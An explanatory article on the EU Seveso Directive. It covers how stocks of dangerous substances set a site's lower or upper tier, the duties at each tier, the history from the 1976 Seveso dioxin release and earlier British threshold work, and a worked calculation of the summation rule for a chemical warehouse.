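# The Seveso Directive: how stocks of dangerous substances set a site's legal tier, and what safety reports do

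## What the Seveso Directive regulates and how its parts fit together

The Seveso Directive is the European Union's law on major chemical accidents. It aims to prevent such accidents at sites that hold large stocks of dangerous substances, and to limit the harm to people and the environment when one happens. It is named after the Italian town of Seveso, where an industrial accident in July 1976 released a cloud of dioxin. The first version of the law dates from 1982. The third and current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), is often called Seveso III and has applied since 1 June 2015.

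The Directive sorts sites into a lower tier and an upper tier by the tonnage of dangerous substances they hold, and upper-tier sites have more duties. Annex I, the Directive's list of these substances, gives two qualifying quantities for most entries. For chlorine they are 10 tonnes and 25 tonnes. If a site holds chlorine and nothing else on the list, it is outside the Directive with 9 tonnes, lower-tier with 12 tonnes and upper-tier with 30 tonnes. The state of the tanks, the alarms and the training of the staff do not affect the tier. Public authorities examine those afterwards, and how closely they must do so depends on the tier.

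### The terms

Article 3 of the Directive gives several ordinary words a precise meaning.

A tier is assigned to an *establishment*, which is the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. One company's tank farm, private railway siding, jetty and warehouse at the same location all belong to one establishment, so spreading a stock over ten sheds does not lower its tier. "Present" also covers substances that the operator expects to have on site, and substances that are not stored there but could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. The tier depends on the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so a fertiliser store that is half empty for most of the year is still assessed on the amount it holds when full.

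The *operator* is the person or company that runs or controls the establishment. National law may extend the term to whoever has decisive economic or technical power over how the plant functions. The *competent authority* is the national body that examines safety reports and inspects sites. A state may appoint several, but only if it fully coordinates their procedures.

A *major accident* is an event, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments while an establishment is operating, involves at least one dangerous substance, and leads to serious danger to human health or the environment. The danger may be immediate or delayed, and inside or outside the establishment. An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt. It must happen at an establishment that the Directive covers, so an explosion at a site just below the qualifying quantities is not legally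 a major accident, even if it is just as dangerous.

The Directive also separates *hazard* from *risk*. A hazard is an intrinsic property of a substance or a physical situation that could cause damage. Chlorine is poisonous, and it stays poisonous however good the tank around it is. Risk is the likelihood that a specific effect occurs within a given period or in given circumstances: for instance, that chlorine from that tank reaches the houses across the road within the next ten years. A thicker tank wall or a better leak detector lowers the risk and leaves the hazard where it was. (Engineers often use "risk" for likelihood multiplied by severity. The legal definition is likelihood alone.)

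### Tier first, safety afterwards

A site's tier depends on how hazardous its substances are and how much of them it holds. Risk becomes relevant later, when the operator has to show what it has done about the hazard.

The two tiers are defined only by the quantities of dangerous substances on site. A lower-tier establishment holds at least the first qualifying quantity but less than the second, and an upper-tier establishment holds the second or more. If a site holds several substances, each below the relevant qualifying quantity, a summation rule adds them as fractions of their qualifying quantities. A site's tier does not depend on its condition, its safety record or protections such as sprinklers and double-walled tanks.

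Article 5 requires every operator to take "all necessary measures" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to be able to show the authority at any time that it has done so. If the measures are seriously deficient, Article 19 requires the state to prohibit the use of the establishment or the part concerned. The operator can appeal the prohibition.

How safely a site operates can also affect how often inspectors visit, because an authority that plans visits by a systematic appraisal of hazards must consider each site's compliance record. A bad record can lead to more visits, and serious deficiencies can lead to a plant's closure, but neither can change its tier.

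A site becomes upper-tier if its operator expands storage past the second quantity, and it can return to the lower tier if the operator runs the stock down. Before making such a change, the operator has to tell the authority and review the site's safety documents. A site can also change tier when nothing on it has changed, for example because a substance has received a new hazard classification. The Directive then allows the operator more time, two years, to produce a safety report.

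### Duties by tier

The table shows who is responsible for each duty. Most duties fall on operators, but public authorities handle land-use controls, inspections and external emergency plans.

| Duty | Article | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take all necessary measures, and prove it on demand | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the authority of the site, its substances, their quantities and the surroundings | 7 | Yes | Yes |
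| Have a written major-accident prevention policy | 8 | Yes; other suitable management arrangements may carry it out | Yes, with a full safety management system |
| Share information with nearby sites where a domino effect is possible | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Land-use controls around the site | 13 | Yes; operator supplies risk information on request | Yes; safety report supplies the information |
| Basic information open to the public at all times | 14(1) | Yes | Yes, with accident scenarios and off-site plans added |
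| Inspection | 20 | Site visit at least every three years, as a rule | Site visit at least every year, as a rule |
| Safety report | 10 | No | Yes |
| Internal emergency plan | 12 | No | Yes |
| External emergency plan | 12 | No | Yes |
| Active information to people who could be affected | 14(2) | No | Yes, at least every five years |

The *major-accident prevention policy*, or MAPP, is a short statement of aims, principles and management responsibility, which the operator must review at least every five years. The *safety management system* is the organisation that puts the policy into practice. It covers who is responsible for what and how the company finds its hazards, controls changes to the plant and learns from near misses. Annex III also lists emergency planning among the matters the system addresses. Lower-tier operators have to take the principles of that annex into account, so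 they still have some emergency planning to do, but the Directive does not require them to draw up the formal internal plan.

Basic information about a site is available, usually online, to anyone who looks for it. It covers the operator's name and address, what the site does, which dangerous substances it has, how the public would be warned and what to do then, and the date of the last site visit. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must receive safety instructions without asking for them, and so must schools, hospitals and other public buildings. Anyone may also request the safety report and the inventory of substances, although the authority can withhold parts of them on grounds such as confidentiality.

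Suppose a company plans to build a depot for 30,000 tonnes of petrol. The second qualifying quantity for petroleum products is 25,000 tonnes, so the depot counts as upper-tier even before it is built.

1. A reasonable time before construction or operation starts, the company sends the authority its notification and its safety report, the document in which it demonstrates that it has identified the hazards and taken the necessary measures. By then it must also have written its prevention policy.
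2. The planning authorities decide whether the depot may stand at that spot. They have to take account of the distance to homes, public buildings and, as far as possible, major roads, and people with an interest in the decision must get an early chance to comment.
3. The competent authority examines the safety report and gives the company its conclusions before work begins. It can forbid the depot from opening.
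4. Before operation starts, the company draws up its internal emergency plan and hands over the information that public authorities need for the external one. The authorities then have two years to write it.
5. Once the depot is running, inspectors visit, the company reviews its safety report at least every five years, and both emergency plans go through a review and a test at least every three.

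In the fourth step, the two years run from the day the information arrives, so the Directive allows a new upper-tier site to operate for a while before any plan exists for the area around it. Member states can close this gap in national law, but the Directive does not require them to.

If the company kept its stock at 20,000 tonnes, the site would be lower-tier. It would still need the notification, the policy, the planning decision and the inspections, but not the safety report or the two emergency plans.

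### What lies outside

Article 2 takes several activities out of the Directive, whatever quantities they involve:

- military establishments, installations and storage facilities;
- hazards from ionising radiation;
- transport of dangerous substances outside covered establishments, by road, rail, inland waterway, sea or air, with the temporary storage that goes with it;
- pipelines and their pumping stations outside covered establishments;
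- mining and quarrying, including extraction through boreholes;
- offshore exploration and extraction of minerals, oil and gas included, and offshore underground gas storage;
- landfill sites.

Several of these exclusions apply to only part of an industry. A rail wagon of chlorine counts towards a factory's tier while it is on the factory's private siding, which is part of the establishment, but not while it is in transit and waiting in a public marshalling yard. The radiation exclusion removes only that type of hazard, so a nuclear plant that stores enough chlorine can still come under the Directive. The mining exclusion does not cover chemical and thermal processing of minerals that involves dangerous substances, or working tailings ponds and dams that contain them. The Directive also covers onshore underground gas storage, for example in salt cavities or disused mines.

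In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council justify excluding certain activities provided that other European or national law gives an equivalent level of safety. Article 2 does not repeat this condition, and a preamble is not binding on its own, so a marshalling yard is outside the Directive even if the transport rules protect its neighbours less well. The preamble leaves it to the European Commission, the Union's executive, to keep looking for significant gaps and propose legislation where it finds them.

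### How many sites

The European Commission reports on the Directive every four years, using figures from the Member States. Its latest edition, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), covers 2019 to 2022. In 2022 there were 11,059 establishments across the 27 countries. On average, 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier, and these shares were stable over the period. So roughly 4,750 sites had to produce a safety report and 6,300 did not.

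Germany has 34% of the establishments, followed by France with 11%, Italy with 9%, Spain with 8% and Poland with 4%. These five countries account for about two thirds of the total.

The Directive covers more than chemical works. The largest category in the report is power generation, supply and distribution, at 15%, ahead of fuel storage at 11% and wholesale and retail at 9%. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a news item that accompanied the figures, also lists drug makers, food and drink producers and farming. The range is this wide because the Directive applies according to how much of a substance is on the site, so it covers warehouses that only store the substance as well as factories that make it.

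### A law addressed to states

A directive is a European law that binds Member States to achieve a result but leaves them to write the rules that achieve it, whereas a regulation applies directly to companies and individuals. Article 34 addresses the Directive to the Member States, and the other articles set out what Member States "shall ensure" that operators do or "shall require" them to do. A refinery near Lyon must therefore submit its safety report to a French authority under French law, and it faces penalties set by France. The Directive requires only that those penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

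States had until 31 May 2015 to transpose the Directive, that is, write it into national law. All of them have told the Commission which measures they adopted, but according to its 2025 report, the Commission had six proceedings open against states for transposing the Directive incorrectly.

The Commission begins such a case with a letter of formal notice. It sent one to Spain in the European Commission's *June infringements package* (2025), over rules on reporting, deadlines for emergency plans at new sites, and clean-up after an accident. Spain had two months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it can issue a reasoned opinion, as it did to Portugal in the European Commission's *November infringements package* (2025). The Commission can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. It took Finland to the Court in October 2026 over issues including inspections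 and public access to information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries face court over landfill waste, accidents, and dolphins* (2026).

The Commission referred Poland to the EU Court of Justice the following month, as Money.pl's *Polska pozwana do TSUE. Skargę skierowała Bruksela* (2026) reported on 19 November. The case began in June 2021. According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), the complaint concerns most of the upper-tier duties: what a safety report must contain and who may read it, emergency plans, land-use planning, and what authorities must do after a major accident. Poland promised to fix its law after the reasoned opinion of December 2024 but had not yet done so. It has about 440 Seveso establishments, 4% of the Union's total. A directive cannot by itself impose a duty on a private company, so where Polish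 law leaves out part of what a safety report must contain, a Polish inspector has no basis for demanding it from the operator.

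## The 1976 Seveso accident and the choice of quantity as the trigger

The Seveso accident happened at a factory in the neighbouring town of Meda, about 20 kilometres north of Milan. The factory belonged to ICMESA, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, which was part of the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche. The building was about thirty years old. People living nearby did not know what the factory made and did not think it was dangerous.

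### What happened at the plant

One of the plant's products was 2,4,5-trichlorophenol, which was used to make a disinfectant. Workers made it in batches, heating tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in a steam-heated reactor. On Saturday 10 July 1976 they stopped a batch before the last step, because Italian law required the plant to shut down for the weekend. They closed off the steam and switched off the stirrer, as they normally did.

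The reactor was heated by exhaust steam from the site's power turbine, usually at 190°C. Other parts of the site were already shutting down, which reduced the load on the turbine and raised the steam temperature to around 300°C. The operators had no instrument that showed this. The steam overheated the reactor wall above the liquid, and with the stirrer off, the wall heated only the upper layer of the mixture. A decomposition that released heat began at 180°C, although safety tests had indicated that such a reaction would start at 230°C. It warmed the mixture for seven hours until the reaction ran away, and at about 12:37 the pressure opened the reactor's relief system.

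About six tonnes of chemicals settled over 18 square kilometres, including 15 to 30 kilograms of TCDD, an extremely poisonous dioxin. At the normal reaction temperature, TCDD forms only at concentrations below one part per million.

ICMESA at first refused to admit that dioxin had escaped. At least a week passed before a public statement confirmed it, and the evacuation of the worst-hit area began 15 days after the release. Officials divided the land by the amount of TCDD in the soil. Zone A, with more than 50 micrograms per square metre, had 736 residents, who all had to leave. The 4,737 people in Zone B stayed but were warned not to eat local produce, and another 31,800 lived in an outer zone with lower levels. Doctors diagnosed chloracne, a skin disease that dioxin causes, in nearly 200 people. Some 3,300 animals had died by the end of July, and by 1978 the authorities had slaughtered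 more than 80,000 to keep dioxin out of food. Later studies found more deaths from cancers of the blood and lymphatic system in the two most contaminated zones, but no consistent rise in deaths overall.

### A poison that was not in stock

A law that counts only stocks would have missed the dioxin that made Seveso famous. A complete inventory of ICMESA's tanks and drums taken the day before the accident would have listed tetrachlorobenzene, caustic soda and trichlorophenol, but not the 15 kilograms of dioxin, which had not yet formed.

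The first Seveso law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC on the major-accident hazards of certain industrial activities* (1982), only partly dealt with this. It listed TCDD with a threshold of 1 kilogram and counted by-products and residues as well as stocks. It also covered substances where "it is recognized that they may be involved", but did not make clear whether these included substances formed only in an accident. Foreseeable abnormal conditions were among the details that a company had to report once it was already above a threshold.

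The second law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), made substances that could form in an accident part of the trigger itself. It defined the "presence" of dangerous substances to include those "which it is believed may be generated during loss of control" of a chemical process. The current Directive keeps the rule, but the test is now whether it is reasonable to foresee that the substance may form, and the loss of control may also happen in storage.

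An operator therefore has to identify which listed substances a runaway reaction or a fire could produce, estimate how much of each, and compare those amounts with the qualifying quantities as if the substances were stored on site. At Seveso, the estimate would have been at least 15 kilograms of TCDD, against a threshold of 1 kilogram.

The rule depends on what people know about the chemistry of their processes. Nearly four years after the accident, Wilson wrote in *Flixborough Versus Seveso*, a paper from Britain's Harwell Laboratory, that the accident's exact cause was still unknown. Wilson thought it was hard to identify every chemical normally present in a complex reaction mixture, and harder still to identify those that might appear under fault conditions. Trichlorophenol was one of the easier cases, because earlier accidents at other plants had produced TCDD and even caused deaths,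 although the contamination had stayed inside the buildings. Even so, ICMESA's figure for the temperature at which the side reaction began was 50 degrees too high. An operator and an inspector can honestly disagree about what is foreseeable far more easily than about the weight of chlorine in a tank.

### Flixborough and the British committee

The idea of selecting sites by quantity is older than the Seveso accident and came mainly from Britain. In 1967 the country's Chief Inspector of Factories warned that industry was using hazardous materials in ever larger amounts, as Pantony and Smith recount in *An Example of HSE's Assessment of Major Hazards* (1982). A 1972 government circular gave local planning authorities a list of substances and quantities, and invited them to consult the factory inspectors before allowing such sites, or new buildings near them. Its drafters admitted that Britain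 had too little experience of such accidents to set the figures without "some arbitrary assumption". According to Marshall's *Quantification as a Means of Control of Toxic Hazards* (1982), the circular also gave planners no way to find out which sites held the listed amounts.

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. A badly designed modification to the plant had failed, and several tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped as a vapour cloud and ignited. The explosion was the subject of a public inquiry and of the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975). According to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a history by an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), it killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 outside it, and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories.

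In response, the government set up an expert body, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which published reports in 1976, 1979 and 1984. It proposed a strategy in which the authorities would first identify the dangerous sites, operators would then assess and control the risks, and planners and emergency services would limit the harm from any accident that still happened. For the first step, a site would count as a major hazard if it held a listed chemical in an amount that the committee thought could cause serious harm beyond the site's boundary.

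The committee wanted two levels, with operators only having to notify HSE at the lower one but having to survey their hazards and show that they could deal with them at ten times that amount. For chlorine these levels were 10 and 100 tonnes. Barrell explained in *Assessment of Chemical Plant for the Proposed Hazardous Installations (Notification and Survey)* that the survey had to assume the largest amount ever found at each location and consider unwanted side reactions.

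The Seveso accident happened during this work. In October 1976 the British MP Mr Skinner asked whether the committee's report would affect a plant at Bolsover that he associated with TCDD. The minister replied that it was too early to say how far the proposals would apply to any particular installation, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 13 October 1976 vol 917 c144W* (1976).

### The case for counting tonnes

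The European Commission gave its reasons in *Proposal for a Council Directive* (Commission of the European Communities, 1979). It said that the risk of a major accident depends on the substances involved, their quantity, the technology and the location. It used the first two to select the sites that needed systematic checking, and left the technology and the location to be considered during the check.

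One argument for this order is that nobody could calculate the likelihood of an accident well enough to base a legal duty on it. Pantony and Smith of HSE wrote that the agency lacked the resources and data for a full analysis of probabilities at a refinery complex, and that estimates became less reliable as plants became more complicated. Marshall showed how inaccurate such estimates could be. If each person living near a large chlorine plant had a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a leak each year, and there were 1,000 such plants in the world with 4,000 people living close to each, leaks would kill about four members of the public a year. The accident record suggested about one death every six years, so the assumed risk was more than twenty times too high.

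Wilson also justified leaving the likelihood of an accident out of his paper's threshold quantities, which measured only how much damage a substance could do. He argued that the purpose of outside control is to make sure that someone reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If a low risk exempted a site, the authority would have to verify that the risk was low before it knew whether the law applied, and by then most of the work would be done. Barrell reported that in a significant number of the early hazard surveys, companies had not supported their key assumptions with data or references, and that HSE could verify them only by spending disproportionate resources.

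The thresholds reflected both the danger of the substances and the authorities' limited capacity to read reports. The Commission restricted the scope of its proposal because too many notifications would have made all monitoring impossible. Williams confirms that the negotiators made a "conscious decision" to spare scarce resources, and accepts that an accident with effects beyond the site boundary could therefore happen at a site the law did not cover.

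### How the figures were set

Wilson's paper describes one way to compare a toxic gas, an explosive and a persistent poison. He estimated how much of each would make one square kilometre unsafe. For a toxic gas, he modelled how the wind would spread a leak. For chlorine, a hole in the tank above the liquid level gave a threshold of 10 tonnes. If the whole tank broke apart, about 2 tonnes would do the same damage, so the threshold depended heavily on the kind of failure he assumed.

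Wilson used the accident record to correct calculations, which could mislead on their own. He set the threshold for ammonium nitrate at 250 tonnes because it had exploded only when there were more than about 250 to 500 tonnes of it, together with an impurity and a detonator or an outside source of heat. In theory, a fairly small amount could cause blast damage over a square kilometre.

For poisons that stay in the ground, he used the formula Q = kC/t, where Q is the threshold quantity, k is a constant, C is the highest concentration that people can safely live with and t is the poison's half-life. Experience at Seveso suggested a limit of 5 micrograms of TCDD per square metre. Five grams spread evenly would bring a square kilometre to that level, which makes it easier to see why legislators set the threshold for dioxin at 1 kilogram when the one for chlorine was in tonnes.

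Wilson called the choice of one square kilometre arbitrary, but his results were generally close to the figures in the draft British regulations. Some differed by up to a factor of five. The European Commission wrote that it had fixed the thresholds for substances that cause cancer "by analogy" with those for the most toxic substances.

Marshall, a safety specialist at the University of Bradford, thought the low thresholds for highly toxic substances were a mistake. A poison needs energy to reach its victims. A gas liquefied under pressure stores that energy, whereas a solid in a drum has almost none. Even chlorine kills far fewer people than its toxicity alone would imply. The gas attack at Ypres in 1915 released roughly 100,000 lethal doses for every soldier who died. Marshall proposed controlling toxic substances only when they were in pressurised systems, usually from 100 million lethal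 doses upwards. For chlorine, that is about 15 tonnes, using his figure of 150 milligrams per lethal dose.

His objection is strong for a kilogram of powder on a shelf but weaker for a reactor, because a runaway reaction can supply the energy to blow the contents out through a vent. Marshall acknowledged this, and it had happened at Seveso.

### The 1982 directive

The accident in Italy turned a mainly British scheme into European law. It "prompted the Community to legislate", according to *Major accident hazards* (2022), a policy history from the Institute for European Environmental Policy. In its proposal, the Commission also cited a 1975 explosion at Beek in the Netherlands, an arsenic release at Manfredonia in Italy two months after Seveso, and the Flixborough accident. It argued that different national safety rules distorted competition. Britain dropped its plan for separate survey regulations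 and tried to shape the European text instead. The draft then stalled over whether a state had to tell its neighbours about hazards near the border. The Council, where the member states' ministers meet, adopted it on 24 June 1982.

Every manufacturer covered by the directive already had today's general duty to take all necessary measures and prove that it had done so. Manufacturers with at least the listed quantities also had to send the authority a notification, which was closer to today's safety report than to today's notification. It described the substances, the processes, the sources of danger, the ways an accident could start, the preventive measures and the emergency plans. The authority had to examine it and make sure that an emergency plan existed for the area outside the site. People who might be affected had to be told what to do in an accident.

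The list for process plants had 178 entries, with quantities from 1 kilogram to 50,000 tonnes. The table compares some of these quantities with the British figures that Marshall collected, all in tonnes.

| Substance | British circular, 1972 | Committee, notification | Committee, survey | Directive, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 5 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Chlorine | 25 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Hydrogen cyanide | 50 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
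| Acrylonitrile | 50 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Ammonia | 250 | 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 50 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |

Most of the European figures are of the same order as the committee's survey levels, but the figure for hydrogen cyanide differs by a factor of ten and the figure for sulphur dioxide by a factor of five, in opposite directions. The experts agreed more on using thresholds than on where to set them.

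The directive had two weaknesses. It applied to process plants only if they belonged to a listed type of installation. It also covered separate storage under another, much shorter list of nine substances or groups, so a warehouse full of pesticides could fall outside the directive. The quantities on the storage list were often higher too. A process plant had to send the full notification at 50 tonnes of chlorine, but a separate store only at 200 tonnes.

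Existing sites also had a long time to comply. They had to send the authority a short declaration by January 1985, but the full information wasn't due until July 1989.

### Bhopal and Basel

In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. *Council Directive 87/216/EEC amending Directive 82/501/EEC* (1987) cut the threshold for that substance from 1 tonne to 150 kilograms. It also cut the thresholds for phosgene, another toxic gas, from 20 tonnes to 750 kilograms, and for chlorine in process plants from 50 tonnes to 25. Williams attributes the revision to Bhopal, although the 1982 directive had already required a review of the lists by January 1986. The revision also raised some thresholds, including the one for nickel powders, which went from 100 kilograms to 1 tonne.

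In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, Switzerland, sent stored chemicals into the Rhine. The second amendment, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/610/EEC amending Directive 82/501/EEC* (1988), changed the threshold quantities and how stocks were counted. It extended the storage rules to 28 named entries and, more importantly, to whole categories such as "very toxic" and "highly flammable", whether the goods were in bulk or in packages. Warehouse keepers now had to add up all the substances in a category, so fifty small lots of different toxic products could together trigger the law. They had to count the most that could be in storage at any one time. The amendment also required states to give safety information to people at risk without waiting for them to ask.

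### What the 1996 directive rebuilt

By then the law was a patchwork. Williams records that Britain had pressed for a full review for years, arguing that the wording was confusing and that the thresholds for different substances should, where possible, represent equal harm. The 1996 directive, often called Seveso II, replaced the old text.

The 1996 Seveso II Directive abolished the list of installation types. The Council of the European Union explained in the preamble that listing some installations and leaving out others with identical hazards could let sources of major accidents escape regulation. The directive applied instead to any establishment that, taken as a whole, held enough dangerous substances. It also dropped the separate thresholds for storage and processing. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, explains that the law is based on the potential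 to cause a major accident, and that the same quantity of a substance should have the same potential wherever it is. It adds that the thresholds identify which sites the law should cover and are not necessarily the smallest amounts that could cause a major accident.

Annex I now had two columns of quantities for all sites, whereas the old law had used two columns only for storage. The quantities divided sites into lower and upper tiers, with broadly the same duties as today. There was also a provision for limiting what some safety reports had to contain. Hazard categories replaced most of the long list of named chemicals, so a newly classified substance could come under the law without an amendment to name it.

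The other additions applied to sites already in a tier. The Commission's analysis had shown that most reported accidents came from management or organisational failures, which tonnage does not measure. Operators therefore had to describe how they managed safety, and upper-tier operators had to show in their safety reports that they had a management system in place. States had to run inspection systems that met common minimum requirements, because differences between countries could leave some people less well protected.

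The Union added land-use planning to the directive because of Bhopal and a 1984 accident in Mexico City, where a gas depot exploded beside a crowded neighbourhood. At Bhopal, too, many people lived close to the plant. States now had to take account of the long-term need to keep hazardous sites a suitable distance from homes. Where homes already stood close to a site, states had to consider extra technical measures so that the risk to people did not increase. The Union amended the directive again in 2003 after an explosion in Toulouse.

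## A chemical warehouse: how stock decides the tier

Suppose a chemical warehouse holds 8 tonnes of chlorine, 100 tonnes of anhydrous (water-free) ammonia and 50 tonnes of toxic pesticides. No single stock is large enough to make the warehouse upper-tier, but the three together are.

To find the tier, the operator matches each stock to an entry in Annex I, looks up its qualifying quantities and adds the stocks as fractions of those quantities. Deciding what counts as stock and which entry it falls under can be harder than this simple arithmetic.

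### Categories and named substances

Part 1 of Annex I lists hazard categories from the CLP Regulation, the EU law on classifying, labelling and packaging chemicals. The regulation sorts substances by properties such as toxicity and flammability. Section H covers health hazards, section P physical hazards such as fire and explosion, section E hazards to aquatic life, and section O substances that react dangerously with water.

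The warehouse's pesticides belong to category H2, which covers substances in the CLP Regulation's acute toxicity category 2 and those in category 3 that are toxic to inhale. The most toxic substances, in acute toxicity category 1, belong to H1, which has threshold quantities ten times lower.

Part 2 names 48 substances and groups of substances, each with its own quantities that replace those of Part 1. Chlorine and anhydrous ammonia are both listed there. The table shows selected quantities from both parts, in tonnes.

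| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier from | Upper tier from |
|---|---|---|
| H1, the most acutely toxic substances | 5 | 20 |
| H2, other highly toxic substances | 50 | 200 |
| P2, flammable gases | 10 | 50 |
| P5c, flammable liquids in ordinary conditions | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| E1, very toxic to aquatic life | 100 | 200 |
| E2, toxic to aquatic life with lasting effects | 200 | 500 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
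| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Hydrogen | 5 | 50 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Petroleum products | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Methyl isocyanate | none | 0.15 |

A named entry can be stricter or more lenient than the category it replaces. Chlorine's toxicity would put it in H2, where the upper tier starts at 200 tonnes, but under its own entry the upper tier starts at 25. Methanol is both toxic and flammable, and when a substance fits several categories in Part 1, the lowest quantities apply. Without its own entry, methanol would therefore fall under the H2 thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but its entry raises them to 500 and 5,000. Ammonia's entry has the same thresholds as H2.

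Petroleum products have some of the highest quantities in the Annex. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018) gives two reasons: the technology and safety systems for petrol are highly standardised, and legislators did not want to cover small petrol stations. The group advises the European Commission on the Directive, and its answers are not legally binding. The first reason complicates the principle that a site's tier ignores safety equipment, because legislators evidently considered the equipment that is normal in the petrol trade when they chose the figure for petrol. But that figure is the same for every operator, even one whose equipment is better or worse than the norm.

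A few entries have no lower-tier quantity. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal, the only threshold is the upper-tier one, 150 kilograms. A site that holds 140 kilograms of it and nothing else on the list is outside the Directive, and another 10 kilograms would make it an upper-tier site.

The threshold quantities mostly don't depend on whether a substance is a gas, a liquid or a solid. The Seveso Expert Group confirmed that powders count the same as other forms unless an entry clearly states otherwise. So 50 tonnes of toxic powder on pallets counts as much as 50 tonnes of an equally toxic gas under pressure. Marshall's 1982 objection applies almost unchanged, since the powder has very little energy to carry it off the site.

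### Adding the fractions

If one stock reaches its upper-tier quantity by itself, the site is upper-tier and there is nothing to add up. If none does, the operator divides each stock by its qualifying quantity and adds the results. The site is in the tier if

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + … ≥ 1

where each q is the tonnage of a stock and each Q is the qualifying quantity for that stock. The test for the upper tier uses the upper-tier quantities, and the test for the lower tier uses the lower-tier ones.

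The warehouse is at least lower-tier, because its 100 tonnes of ammonia exceed the lower-tier quantity of 50. For the upper tier, the sum is

8/25 + 100/200 + 50/200 = 0.32 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 1.07

The total is above 1, so the warehouse is upper-tier.

If the operator cuts the ammonia to 80 tonnes, its fraction falls to 0.40 and the total to 0.97, and the warehouse becomes lower-tier. Any ammonia stock below 86 tonnes would be enough, but at 86 the total is 1.00 and the site is still upper-tier. One tonne of chlorine counts as much in the sum as eight tonnes of ammonia, so the operator could instead remove 2 tonnes of chlorine, which would bring the total to 0.99, the same as removing 16 tonnes of ammonia.

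Suppose the operator instead keeps all the stock and installs alarms throughout the building, a double-walled tank for the ammonia, and scrubbers to wash toxic gas out of the air. The total remains 1.07, because the formula uses only tonnages and the figures from Annex I. These measures may well protect the town more than removing 20 tonnes of ammonia would, but unless the Annex changes, they cannot affect whether the operator has to write a safety report.

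By convention, the formula also adds dangers linearly, so half the qualifying quantity of chlorine plus half that of ammonia counts the same as the full quantity of either. The warehouse's total is 1.07 whether the chlorine drums and the ammonia tank share a building, where a fire could release both, or stand 300 metres apart, where an accident would probably release only one. A site with 24 tonnes of chlorine and nothing else has a total of 0.96 and is lower-tier, although it has three times as much chlorine as the warehouse and is arguably more dangerous to its neighbours.

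### Three sums instead of one

The 1.07 is the total for health hazards. The Seveso Directive requires the operator to repeat the calculation for physical hazards and for environmental hazards, and the site falls in the tier if any of the three totals is 1 or more.

A substance goes into every sum that matches one of its properties. Chlorine is toxic, very toxic to aquatic life, and an oxidising gas, so it can make other materials burn. Ammonia is toxic, flammable and very toxic to aquatic life. Both therefore appear in all three sums. The Seveso Expert Group used chlorine as an example to explain that, in each sum, the stock of a named substance is divided by that substance's own quantity, not the category's.

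For the upper tier, the warehouse's results are as follows, if the pesticides have no relevant hazard apart from their toxicity to people.

| Stock | Health | Physical | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 t chlorine | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 100 t ammonia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 t H2 pesticides | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Pesticides are often dangerous to aquatic life as well. If these belong to category E1, they add 50/200 to the environmental sum, which then also reaches 1.07. If they belong to the less severe E2, they add 50/500 and the total is 0.92. Even if they came dissolved in an ordinary flammable solvent, they would add only 50/50,000, or 0.001, to the physical sum. In each of these cases, cutting the ammonia to 80 tonnes still leaves all three sums below 1.

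With separate sums, a small amount of poison and a small amount of fuel can't combine to put a site in a higher tier. That makes sense if they would harm people in different ways, but it leaves out how they can act together. A site might hold 120 tonnes of H2 toxics that do not burn and 30,000 tonnes of flammable liquids that are not toxic, each at 0.6 of its upper-tier quantity. The two stocks go into different sums, so the site is lower-tier, even if a fire in the fuel would send the toxics into the air.

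The sums do not include section O. A site could hold 90 tonnes of a substance that reacts violently with water and 90 tonnes of another that gives off flammable gas when wet. Each has a lower-tier quantity of 100 tonnes, so the Directive would not apply unless the substances also had hazards from another section.

### What counts as stock

The formula uses the maximum quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so even a brief seasonal peak counts in full. The Seveso Expert Group confirmed that the Directive has no exemption for sites that exceed a threshold for less than six months. It also noted that a site whose stock temporarily falls below a threshold may prefer to keep complying, because otherwise it would have to resubmit its notification and safety report when the stock returned. Authorities have some room to treat occasional stock more lightly once a site is upper-tier.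 According to the European Commission, one reason they have given for excusing sites from an external emergency plan is that dangerous substances were not continuously present.

"Likely to be present" leaves more room for disagreement. The distributor may own a tank that can hold 100 tonnes of ammonia, have a permit for 90 and plan never to keep more than 80. The sum is 1.07, 1.02 or 0.97, depending on which figure the authority accepts. According to the Seveso Expert Group, the choice between expected quantities, capacities and permitted quantities depends on the type of site and on national practice. Two identical warehouses on either side of a border could therefore be in different tiers. Annex I also gives no explicit rule for cases where chlorine stocks peak in summer and ammonia stocks in spring. The words "at any one time" suggest that the operator should look for the worst single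 day, but the operator would need convincing records to rely on this.

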